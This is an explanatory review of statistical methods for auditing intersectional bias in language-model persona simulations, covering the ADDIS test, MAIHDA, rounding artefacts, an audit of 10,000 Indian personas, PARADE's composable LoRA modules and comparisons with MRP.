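Rahul and colleagues acknowledge that the 84 percent figure is somewhat optimistic, because they planted a pattern that their test had already found in real answers. When they planted five interactions in random strata and random directions, ADDIS found 95 percent of those measuring 1 standard deviation, 52 percent of those measuring 0.5 and 2 percent of those measuring 0.2. An unflagged stratum may therefore still have a modest interaction.

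Ordinary regression does almost as well as ADDIS in some settings. Rahul and colleagues fitted interaction terms to each outcome separately, allowed for unequal noise between strata and corrected for the number of tests. On nine summary scores, this method produced a false flag in 9.3 percent of datasets and found 76 percent of the interactions in the realistic pattern. When an interaction affected only one individual question, regression detected it in 97 percent of cases, but about half of its flags were wrong. ADDIS detected it in 53 percent of cases, because it dilutes a change in one answer across all the others. Most of the improvement over the single-attribute rule therefore comes from comparing each stratum with an additive prediction, which several methods can do.

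### Interactions created by rounding

The results so far are for continuous answers, but models and survey respondents usually answer in whole points. Suppose a persona's underlying score is 2.2 and the boundary between answering 2 and answering 3 is 2.5. If each of two identities adds 0.2, either one alone raises the score to 2.4 and leaves the answer at 2, but both together raise the score to 2.6 and the answer to 3.

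Rahul and colleagues rounded another set of artificial data whose underlying scores were additive. After rounding, between 660 and 724 of the 738 strata were no longer additive on the answer scale. Most departures were tiny, but an average of 3.35 strata per dataset had departures large enough that ADDIS was likely to detect them. The researchers did not count flags in these strata as false.

| Test on rounded answers | Datasets with a false flag | Planted interactions found | Share of flags that were correct |
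|---|---|---|---|
| ADDIS | 20.0% | 78% | 72% |
| MAIHDA | 96.7% | 76% | 28% |
| Regression for each question | 99.3% | 59% | 20% |

If every flag in data without planted interactions counts as false, the figure for ADDIS doubles to 40 percent. Rahul and colleagues' preregistration, read literally, requires this stricter count, so they report both figures. To check whether the extra flags came from rounding or from a fault in the test, they kept the noise of the rounded answers but made the expected answers exactly additive. ADDIS then flagged something in only 4.7 percent of datasets, so the test handles coarse answers properly, and the extra flags reflect interactions that rounding creates.

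Whether those interactions matter depends on what the auditor is measuring. If an employer sees only a model's whole-number ratings, a one-point penalty for just one combination affects applicants, even if two small additive effects produce it. An auditor studying how a model represents people's underlying attitudes should treat the same penalty as an artefact. For that purpose, Rahul and colleagues recommend confirming individual flags with an ordinal model, which treats answers as ordered categories separated by boundaries on a continuous scale.

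### Whether the comparison with MAIHDA is fair

The 96.7 percent for MAIHDA means it flagged at least one additive stratum in 29 of 30 datasets. Rahul and colleagues do not state what counted as a flag, only that they ran each published method with its own null, correction and decision rule. Evans and colleagues advise analysts to look for individual strata with significant interactions, which usually means a 95 percent interval excludes zero. If Rahul and colleagues followed this practice, they applied the threshold to each stratum separately, and shrinkage was the only protection against false alarms from testing so many strata.

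*Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality* warned in 2019 that shrinkage, which advocates of MAIHDA often present as sufficient protection, is sufficient only under assumptions that are likely to fail. Rounding makes those assumptions especially doubtful because it produces many tiny interactions and a few larger ones, while MAIHDA assumes that interactions follow a bell curve.

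Several features of the comparison still favour ADDIS. Its threshold was designed to limit the chance of any false flag in a dataset, which is what the headline figure measures, whereas MAIHDA was designed to estimate every stratum's mean. The strata excused for rounding were also those that ADDIS was likely to detect. If MAIHDA detected other real interactions created by rounding, each counted as an error. Rahul and colleagues also ran MAIHDA on only 30 of the rounded datasets and none of the continuous ones, because it was slow.

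Rahul and colleagues also used MAIHDA in an unusual way. Standard MAIHDA would define strata by all six attributes at once, giving 13,680 possible strata for 10,000 personas, so most would be empty or contain one persona. They instead scored strata defined by two attributes, so each persona belongs to many strata. They describe their version only as adding a random intercept for every subgroup to the additive model.

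These problems probably don't explain the whole difference. MAIHDA found about as many planted interactions as ADDIS, but its flags were correct much less often. Even under the strictest count, 40 percent of MAIHDA's flags would be correct, against at least 96.7 percent of ADDIS's. Auditors therefore shouldn't treat every MAIHDA interval that excludes zero as a discovery, especially with rating-scale answers. The benchmark scored only the flags, so it doesn't show that MAIHDA's estimates of stratum means are poor. An auditor could keep those estimates and use null datasets to set a stricter threshold for flagging, although refitting a slow model thousands of times may be impractical.

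### What models assumed about 10,000 Indian personas

The audit covered 13 open models with up to 24 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, Phi and Qwen families, plus DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each persona appeared in a short scene, such as a crowd waiting for a ferry, that mentioned the person's gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. The models rated the person on 82 items from five questionnaires, which measure the Big Five personality traits, enjoyment of thinking, empathic concern, anxiety and depression.

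Rahul and colleagues assigned most attributes independently, so that combinations that are rare in the population appeared as often as common ones. They chose religion to fit the persona's caste, so they did not test combinations of caste and religion. They also excluded 47 combinations of caste and class with fewer than 50 personas. These exclusions left the 738 strata.

On the nine summary scores, ADDIS flagged an average of 22 strata per open model, or 3.0 percent. The single-attribute rule with shuffled identities flagged 52, or 7.1 percent. Only about nine strata per model were on both lists, so the rule missed more than half of the correct list as well as adding to it. In DeepSeek's answers to the individual items, the second-strongest interaction was for elderly transgender people, who were closer to the average than one of their two identities was alone, so the single-attribute rule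 could not have flagged them at any threshold.

ADDIS flagged more strata (7.5 percent) when it used the individual items, which contain more information than the summary scores. The share of strata that "interact" therefore depends on how the auditor summarizes the answers, as well as on the model and sample size.

Gender identity crossed with sexual orientation was the largest pairing in every model on the summary scores. Its 12 strata made up less than 2 percent of those tested but accounted for a third of all flags. Queer transgender people and heterosexual transgender people were flagged in all 13 open models, and queer men in 12. These flags are not independent, because one strong interaction distorts the averages for its row and column, which leaves residuals in neighbouring strata. When Rahul and colleagues added a separate term for queer transgender people to the regression, queer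 men remained significant in only four of the 12 models. When they added a term for queer men instead, the effect for queer transgender people remained significant in all 13.

Models typically described queer transgender people as more extraverted, more agreeable and less anxious than the sum of the two labels' separate effects would predict. The differences are small in practical terms. A typical model's anxiety score for them was 0.28 points lower than predicted, on a scale from 0 to 21. The differences may arise because "transgender" already evokes much of what "queer" evokes, so the second label adds less than usual, but nobody has tested this explanation.

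### Changing two labels at a time

The audit flagged no stratum involving caste in more than four of the 13 open models. This could mean that models simply add the effects of caste to those of other attributes, or that the audit had too few personas to detect an interaction. With 31 castes and six classes, the average caste-class combination has only about 54 personas.

Rahul and colleagues ran a more direct check. They took a persona who was Brahmin (traditionally the highest caste group) and rich, then changed the caste to Dalit (a group historically subjected to "untouchability"), the class to poor working class, or both. The interaction is the effect of changing class for the Dalit version minus its effect for the Brahmin version. Everything else, including the scene, stayed the same, so most of the noise cancels out. The experiment tested one combination chosen in advance, so it didn't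 need a threshold strict enough for 738 combinations.

They did the same for three other pairs of changes. They used one of these pairs, adult to senior citizen and middle class to upper middle class, as a baseline because they expected little interaction between the two changes.

| Labels changed | Median size of interaction | Open models in which it clearly exceeds the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
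| Man to transgender person, heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 |
| Brahmin to Dalit, rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 |
| Man to woman, heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 |
| Adult to senior citizen, middle to upper middle class | 0.47 | – |

The caste–class interaction was therefore almost as large as the one for queer transgender people. The main audit, however, had flagged poor working-class Dalits in only two models on the individual items and in none on the summary scores. Models generally rated this group as more conscientious, less extraverted and less neurotic than the effects of changing caste and class separately would predict. The effects on anxiety and depression were positive in some models and negative in others.

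These interactions are measured from a reference group, such as rich Brahmins, rather than from the averages used in the main audit, so their sizes aren't comparable with the earlier residuals. The experiment also covers only one pair of castes and one pair of classes. It shows that a broad search can miss an interaction, but not how common such interactions are across the other castes. This approach also requires the auditor to suspect a combination before testing it.

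### New wording and new personas

Rahul and colleagues repeated the audit with two rewordings of the prompts, using 3,000 personas and 12 models. The rewordings changed the scenes, questions, answer labels and general instructions but kept the identity labels. Ten models under one rewording and eight under the other still showed interactions in at least two of four key strata combining gender and orientation.

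The direction of the effect was much less stable. With the original wording and the same smaller sample, seven of the 12 models attributed significantly less anxiety to queer transgender people than the sum of the separate identity effects would predict. Five models did so with the first rewording, and one did with the second. An auditor who used a single wording could therefore report that the effects of two stigmatized identities partly cancel out, when another wording would not support that claim. In all 13 open models, the scenes also affected the answers more than identity did, at least on the individual items.

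In a fresh sample of 5,000 personas, only about half of the flagged strata were flagged again across five models. Some of these losses are to be expected, because the new sample was half the size and strata that barely passed the threshold the first time would often fail the second time even if their interactions were real. The two transgender strata were flagged again in all five models, and queer men were flagged again in all five on the individual items and in four on the summary scores. A pattern that recurs across models and samples is much better evidence of a real interaction than a single flagged stratum.

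Some of the outcomes are also doubtful measures. If a set of items measures one trait, a model's answers to them should rise and fall together. Answers to the anxiety items usually did (median reliability 0.83), but answers to the openness items did not (0.35), so an interaction in "openness" may have little to do with openness.

### From attributed distress to values

The audit covered personality and distress, not values. A model that attributes less anxiety than expected to queer transgender people may still attribute the expected politics and morals to them. The audit also doesn't show whether real people's answers differ in the same way from the sum of the separate demographic effects. To find out, Rahul and colleagues suggest applying their test to human answers to the same questionnaires.

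An auditor could apply the method to a value survey by giving a model personas with several attributes, collecting their simulated answers, and testing every two-attribute stratum on both the whole profile and each question. Human data would be harder to test this way. The requirement of 50 people per stratum would exclude the roughly thirty Black Republicans in a wave of the American Trends Panel, and real attributes are correlated, which makes main effects harder to separate than in a sample designed for the purpose.

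A short list of flags also doesn't show that the model uses every identity. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that models told two identities mostly use one, while Rahul and colleagues found that only 3 percent of strata were non-additive. Both results can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared answers to prompts that named two identities with answers to prompts that named one, whereas Rahul and colleagues estimated main effects from personas whose prompts always named six. If a model ignored religion whenever a prompt also mentioned class, religion would have no main effect in such data, the answers would be perfectly additive, and ADDIS would flag nothing. ADDIS can detect a model that uses religion for some classes and ignores it for others, but detecting one that ignores religion for every class requires single-identity prompts or human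 answers for comparison.

### Other tests of intersectional bias

Most recent tests of intersectional bias in language models have no additive baseline. *HINTER* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) replaced words in existing texts and checked whether a model's answer changed. A bias counts as hidden if changing two identities alters the answer but changing either one alone does not. GPT-3.5 rated one film review as negative, and still did when "people" became "trans women" or when "British" became "Pakistani", but rated it as positive when both changed. Across 18 models, 16.62 percent of the errors involving two identities were hidden.

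Rounding produces the same pattern. Two effects can each be too small to push an answer across a boundary, but large enough to do so when added together. When Rahul and colleagues applied the rule to their experiments with changed labels, it flagged every pair of changes in every model, including the yardstick. It also flagged nearly every question in simulated additive data. Souani and colleagues are still right that tests of single attributes miss some inputs on which a model fails. A developer can use their method to find those inputs without knowing whether an interaction causes the failures.

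*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) converted existing fairness tests into 479,066 versions with two or more attributes and paired each with its source. The ranking of ten models depended on which attributes the test combined. Adding attributes often changed individual answers in both directions, even when the overall score barely moved. This is evidence that a fairness score for single attributes may not hold for combinations, but comparing each version with its source doesn't separate the main effect of an added attribute from an interaction between attributes.

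*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) compared six models' answers across groups defined by race and gender or by race and socioeconomic status. When a question contained enough information to answer it, models were more accurate if the correct answer fitted a stereotype about race and status. For race and gender, five of the six were more accurate if the correct answer contradicted a stereotype. Here too, the results for combined groups are not compared with an additive prediction.

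A two-way analysis of variance provides a simple additive baseline. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI résumé screening, used one to test whether the effect of gender differed between Black, Hispanic and White candidates. In ratings of well-qualified candidates for a human resources job, two versions of Gemini showed an interaction, with p-values of 0.023 and 0.029. The audit describes these tests as exploratory, and it compared 13 versions of commercial chatbots. If each version was tested once and there were no real interactions, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about even. Neither Gemini result would pass a correction for 13 tests, which would require a p-value below about 0.004.

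## Models built to add demographic effects

Language models given two identities in a prompt mostly use one of them, whereas real people's answers come close to the sum of the shifts associated with each identity. A developer could therefore take the identities out of the prompt and build the addition into the model. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this with PARADE, a system described in *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*. They trained one small module for each attribute value, such as "woman" or "Muslim". To simulate someone, PARADE adds up the modules for their attributes.

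The modules use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's original weights and adds a small trainable correction to them. For the World Values Survey, Cao and colleagues used eight attributes: gender, age group, country, religion, education, marital status, employment and urban or rural residence. These attributes have 106 values in total, so PARADE needs 106 demographic modules. Training a separate module for every possible profile would require more than 3.4 million modules, and most would have no data. The 700 respondents in the training sample had 678 different profiles.

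### When shifts add in the logits

A language model gives each possible answer a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. On a yes-or-no question, the difference between the two logits is the log-odds of saying yes. Adding logit shifts therefore gives the log-odds version of the additive prediction.

Cao and colleagues derive this rule from an assumption called *conditional independence*. It means that among people who gave the same answer to a question, knowing one attribute reveals nothing about the others. The share of people with both identities among those who gave an answer is then the product of the two separate shares. Applying Bayes' rule to each share gives

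p(answer | A and B) ∝ p(answer | A) × p(answer | B) ÷ p(answer)

Dividing by the answer's overall popularity is necessary because both single-identity figures already include it, just as two attribute means both include the grand mean. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the shift for the pair equals the shift for A plus the shift for B.

Here is an invented population of 200 people in which the assumption holds.

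| | Agree | Disagree | Odds of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 100 | 1 to 1 |
| People with identity A | 60 | 20 | 3 to 1 |
| People with identity B | 50 | 25 | 2 to 1 |
| People with both | 30 | 5 | 6 to 1 |

Among those who agree, 60 percent have A, 50 percent have B and 30 percent have both, which is 60 percent of 50 percent. The same holds among those who disagree (20, 25 and 5 percent). The formula correctly predicts odds of 3 × 2 ÷ 1, or 6 to 1.

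Now suppose that only 15 of the people who agree have both identities, while the totals for A and B stay the same. The true odds for the pair drop to 3 to 1, but the formula still predicts 6 to 1, an error caused by a real interaction between the two identities.

The formula can also be wrong when there is no interaction, because it counts some effects twice when identities are correlated. In the earlier population of 100 people, it predicts about 55 percent agreement among Black Republicans instead of 50, even though the effects of race and party are additive in both log-odds and percentage points.

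### How PARADE learns its modules

Cao and colleagues use the assumption only to motivate the design, and their training method should reduce the double counting. They first train a shared module on survey questions with no demographics and randomly chosen answers, which teaches the model to reply with a valid option number without teaching it any opinion. They then freeze that module and train the demographic modules on real answers. For each respondent, all eight relevant modules are trained together. This resembles a regression with a coefficient for each attribute value, in which the coefficient for "Black" doesn't have to include the effect of party.

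PARADE also learns a weight between 0.5 and 1.5 for each attribute. All values of an attribute share its weight, so religion has the same weight for Muslims and Protestants. The weight doesn't depend on the question or on the person's other attributes, so it can't make religion count for more among women than among men.

Adding the corrections does not guarantee that their effects on the model's answers are additive. The corrections add exactly within a single layer for a fixed input, but each corrected layer changes the input to the next, and the layers between them are nonlinear. For example, a unit might output its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. If the input starts at −1 and A and B each add 1, either one alone leaves the output at 0, but both together raise it to 1, so two additive corrections produce an interaction. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that adding weights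 is only approximately the same as adding logits, and that PARADE has no explicit way to represent interactions. It may still learn some real interactions through the nonlinear layers, or produce false ones.

### Results on unseen combinations

Cao and colleagues tested PARADE on three base models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, using the World Values Survey and SocioBench, a collection of international social surveys on ten subjects. None of the test questions or respondents appeared in training. In one test, each respondent's full combination of eight demographic values was also absent from training, although each individual value had appeared.

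The table shows the *earth mover's distance* on that test, which is how far the simulated answers would have to move along the answer scale to match the real distribution. It ranges from 0, for a perfect match, to 1.

| Base model | World Values Survey: PARADE | Best other method | SocioBench: PARADE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.200 | 0.225 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.172 | 0.217 | 0.183 | 0.202 |
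| Ministral-3-8B | 0.131 | 0.213 | 0.202 | 0.191 |

PARADE beat every other method, including persona prompts, invented life stories and several kinds of trained module, in five of the six comparisons. Its World Values Survey scores were almost the same as on the ordinary test. Cao and colleagues conclude that PARADE's modules capture reusable effects of single attributes.

The two tests may hardly differ, however. Cao and colleagues found 915 eligible respondents with unseen combinations, apparently among the 1,000 they had held back for testing. If so, most people in the ordinary test also had unseen combinations. A combination counts as unseen even if it differs from a training profile only in, say, urban or rural residence. A new Muslim woman's combination could therefore count as unseen even if many Muslim women appeared in training.

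The study doesn't test interactions. It pools the answers of everyone sampled for a question before comparing the distributions, so errors for different strata can cancel out. A simulator that ignored identity and picked answers at random in the right proportions would score very well. Some of PARADE's advantage may come simply from varying its answers. An ordinary LoRA module trained without demographics receives the same input for every respondent, so it tends to give everyone the same answer, which this measure penalizes heavily. When predicting individual answers to the World Values Survey, PARADE was right 47.5 to 48.3 percent of the time, compared with 46.2 to 47.2 percent for the ordinary module.

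Sampling noise is another problem, especially in SocioBench, where the test of unseen combinations had only ten respondents per subject. If ten real and ten simulated people drew their answers from the same evenly spread distribution, the distance would still average about 0.16. Scores of 0.18 to 0.20 are only slightly higher, so it is hard to tell the methods apart. With 100 people, as in the World Values Survey test, the same calculation gives about 0.05, so PARADE's lead there is more convincing.

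The evidence for the learned weights is weaker. Fixing them all at 1 raised Ministral's error on the ordinary test from 0.131 to 0.163. But a small change to the training penalty that keeps the demographic modules from overlapping with the shared one raised the error on validation data by about as much (from 0.125 to 0.161). Cao and colleagues trained each version once, so chance could explain the difference.

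### The standard survey method

Cao and colleagues compared PARADE only with other uses of language models, not with *multilevel regression and poststratification* (MRP), the survey method that Rennard and Xypolopoulos recommend as a benchmark. In MRP, the analyst fits a multilevel model that predicts answers from demographics and place, then averages the predictions, weighting each by the known number of people of that type in the population (Goplerud, 2024, *Re-Evaluating Machine Learning for MRP*). The estimate for a single stratum that the model already defines is the model's prediction, because there is nothing to average. Like MAIHDA, MRP uses shrinkage.

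MRP can be purely additive or include interactions. Ghitza and Gelman (2013), in *Deep Interactions with MRP*, used many interactions to estimate turnout and vote choice in small subgroups of American voters. Shrinkage keeps an interaction close to zero unless the data support it. Goplerud compared MRP with and without interactions on 89 policy questions. Except in the largest samples, errors were about 1 to 3 percent larger without them. These were errors in state averages, where interactions between demographic groups can partly cancel, so the gain for a particular stratum could be larger.

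Adding interactions also creates problems. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) warns that including all possible interactions can make estimates unstable. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) points out that analysts have to specify or discover the relevant interactions, which becomes harder as the number of attributes grows.

*Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026) compared MRP with simulated respondents. The data were Korean survey answers about use of services such as YouTube and messaging apps, divided into 14 strata by sex and age. Kim removed one stratum at a time from the sample and estimated it from the others. The table shows the average error with a sample of 50 people.

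| Estimate of the missing stratum | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Simulated answers, uncorrected | 14.4 |
| Additive MRP | 11.1 |
| MRP with a sex–age interaction and smoother age effects | 9.9 |
| Simulated answers, corrected for bias seen in other strata | 9.5 |
| Additive MRP with simulated answers as an extra predictor | 8.3 |

With 800 people, the error of additive MRP fell to 4.6 points, while the uncorrected simulation stayed at 14.4. The combined method in the last row was still about 0.9 points better than additive MRP. It uses the simulation's pattern across strata and sets that pattern's weight from real answers. Kim developed this method and the stronger version of MRP after the main comparison, so both results need replication. The stronger version's gain may also come mostly from the smoother age effects, since a missing stratum provides no data on its own interaction.

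MRP needs real answers to the question being estimated. PARADE can answer new questions, and that is its clearest advantage.

### Training on one group's feedback

Another way to build group differences into a model is to train it on ratings from a single group. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies. They then trained separate versions of seven models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black people.

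The resulting differences were small but fairly consistent. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. Training on White people's ratings produced scores 0.046 higher than training on Black people's, and training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and Ali and colleagues report 85 percent agreement between it and human experts. However, a single judge's scores may fit some groups' idea of emotional awareness better than others'.

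None of these comparisons crosses two attributes. A model trained on Black raters' feedback also reflects those raters' mix of parties and genders, so adding its shift to that of a model trained on conservatives' feedback could count some effects twice. Agreement within each group was also low (0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect). Training a separate model for each combination of attributes would avoid the double counting, but each model would have far fewer ratings to learn from.

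### Choosing the attributes for each question

PARADE uses the same eight attributes for every question, whereas *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a language model choose them each time. The method always includes age and gender, and the model adds education, religion or ethnicity when they seem relevant. The model then generates several viewpoints for each combination, predicts the answers for each viewpoint and averages them. On health questions, accuracy fell most when the attributes were fixed, but on a broader set of opinion questions it fell more when the model generated only one viewpoint per group.

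Wu and colleagues estimate how common each combination is by multiplying the population shares of its attributes. In the population of 100 people, this would put Black Republicans at 4.6 percent when they are really 1 percent. They acknowledge the problem and use a language model to filter out implausible combinations, though they warn that the filter can also remove real minorities. Weighting every remaining group equally worked slightly better overall than using the estimated shares.

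Attribute selection can also hide interactions. A method that keeps only attributes with clear main effects could drop one that has no average effect on a question but still matters for one group.

Unlike Cao and colleagues, Wu and colleagues checked their predictions against real combined groups, using individual answers from Pew and the World Values Survey, which is closer to the test an auditor needs. Generating several viewpoints reduced the error for these groups by 30 percent, but it also makes predictions less extreme, which could reduce the error without representing any group better. Wu and colleagues did not compare their results with an additive prediction.

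### What an auditor should ask for

The developer of a system like PARADE should hold out whole strata from training. To test the system on Muslim women, for example, the developer should exclude every Muslim woman from the training data but keep Muslim men and non-Muslim women. The auditor should then score each stratum separately on many questions.

Each score needs two benchmarks. One is the additive prediction from real people's answers, ideally from a regression or MRP fitted without the held-out stratum. The other is the total variation distance expected from sampling noise alone, about 0.07 for 100 respondents and four equally popular answers. If the additive prediction scores 0.10, a system that scores 0.15 is less accurate than simple addition, and one that scores 0.10 is no more accurate. Only a score reliably between 0.07 and 0.10 would suggest that the system captures something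 specific to the combination.

PARADE also allows a direct test of whether demographic effects are additive in its outputs. An auditor can swap the gender module, the religion module or both, keep the other six fixed, and measure the interaction in the logits. Comparing this with the interaction in real answers would show whether the nonlinear layers reproduce real departures from additivity or introduce false ones.
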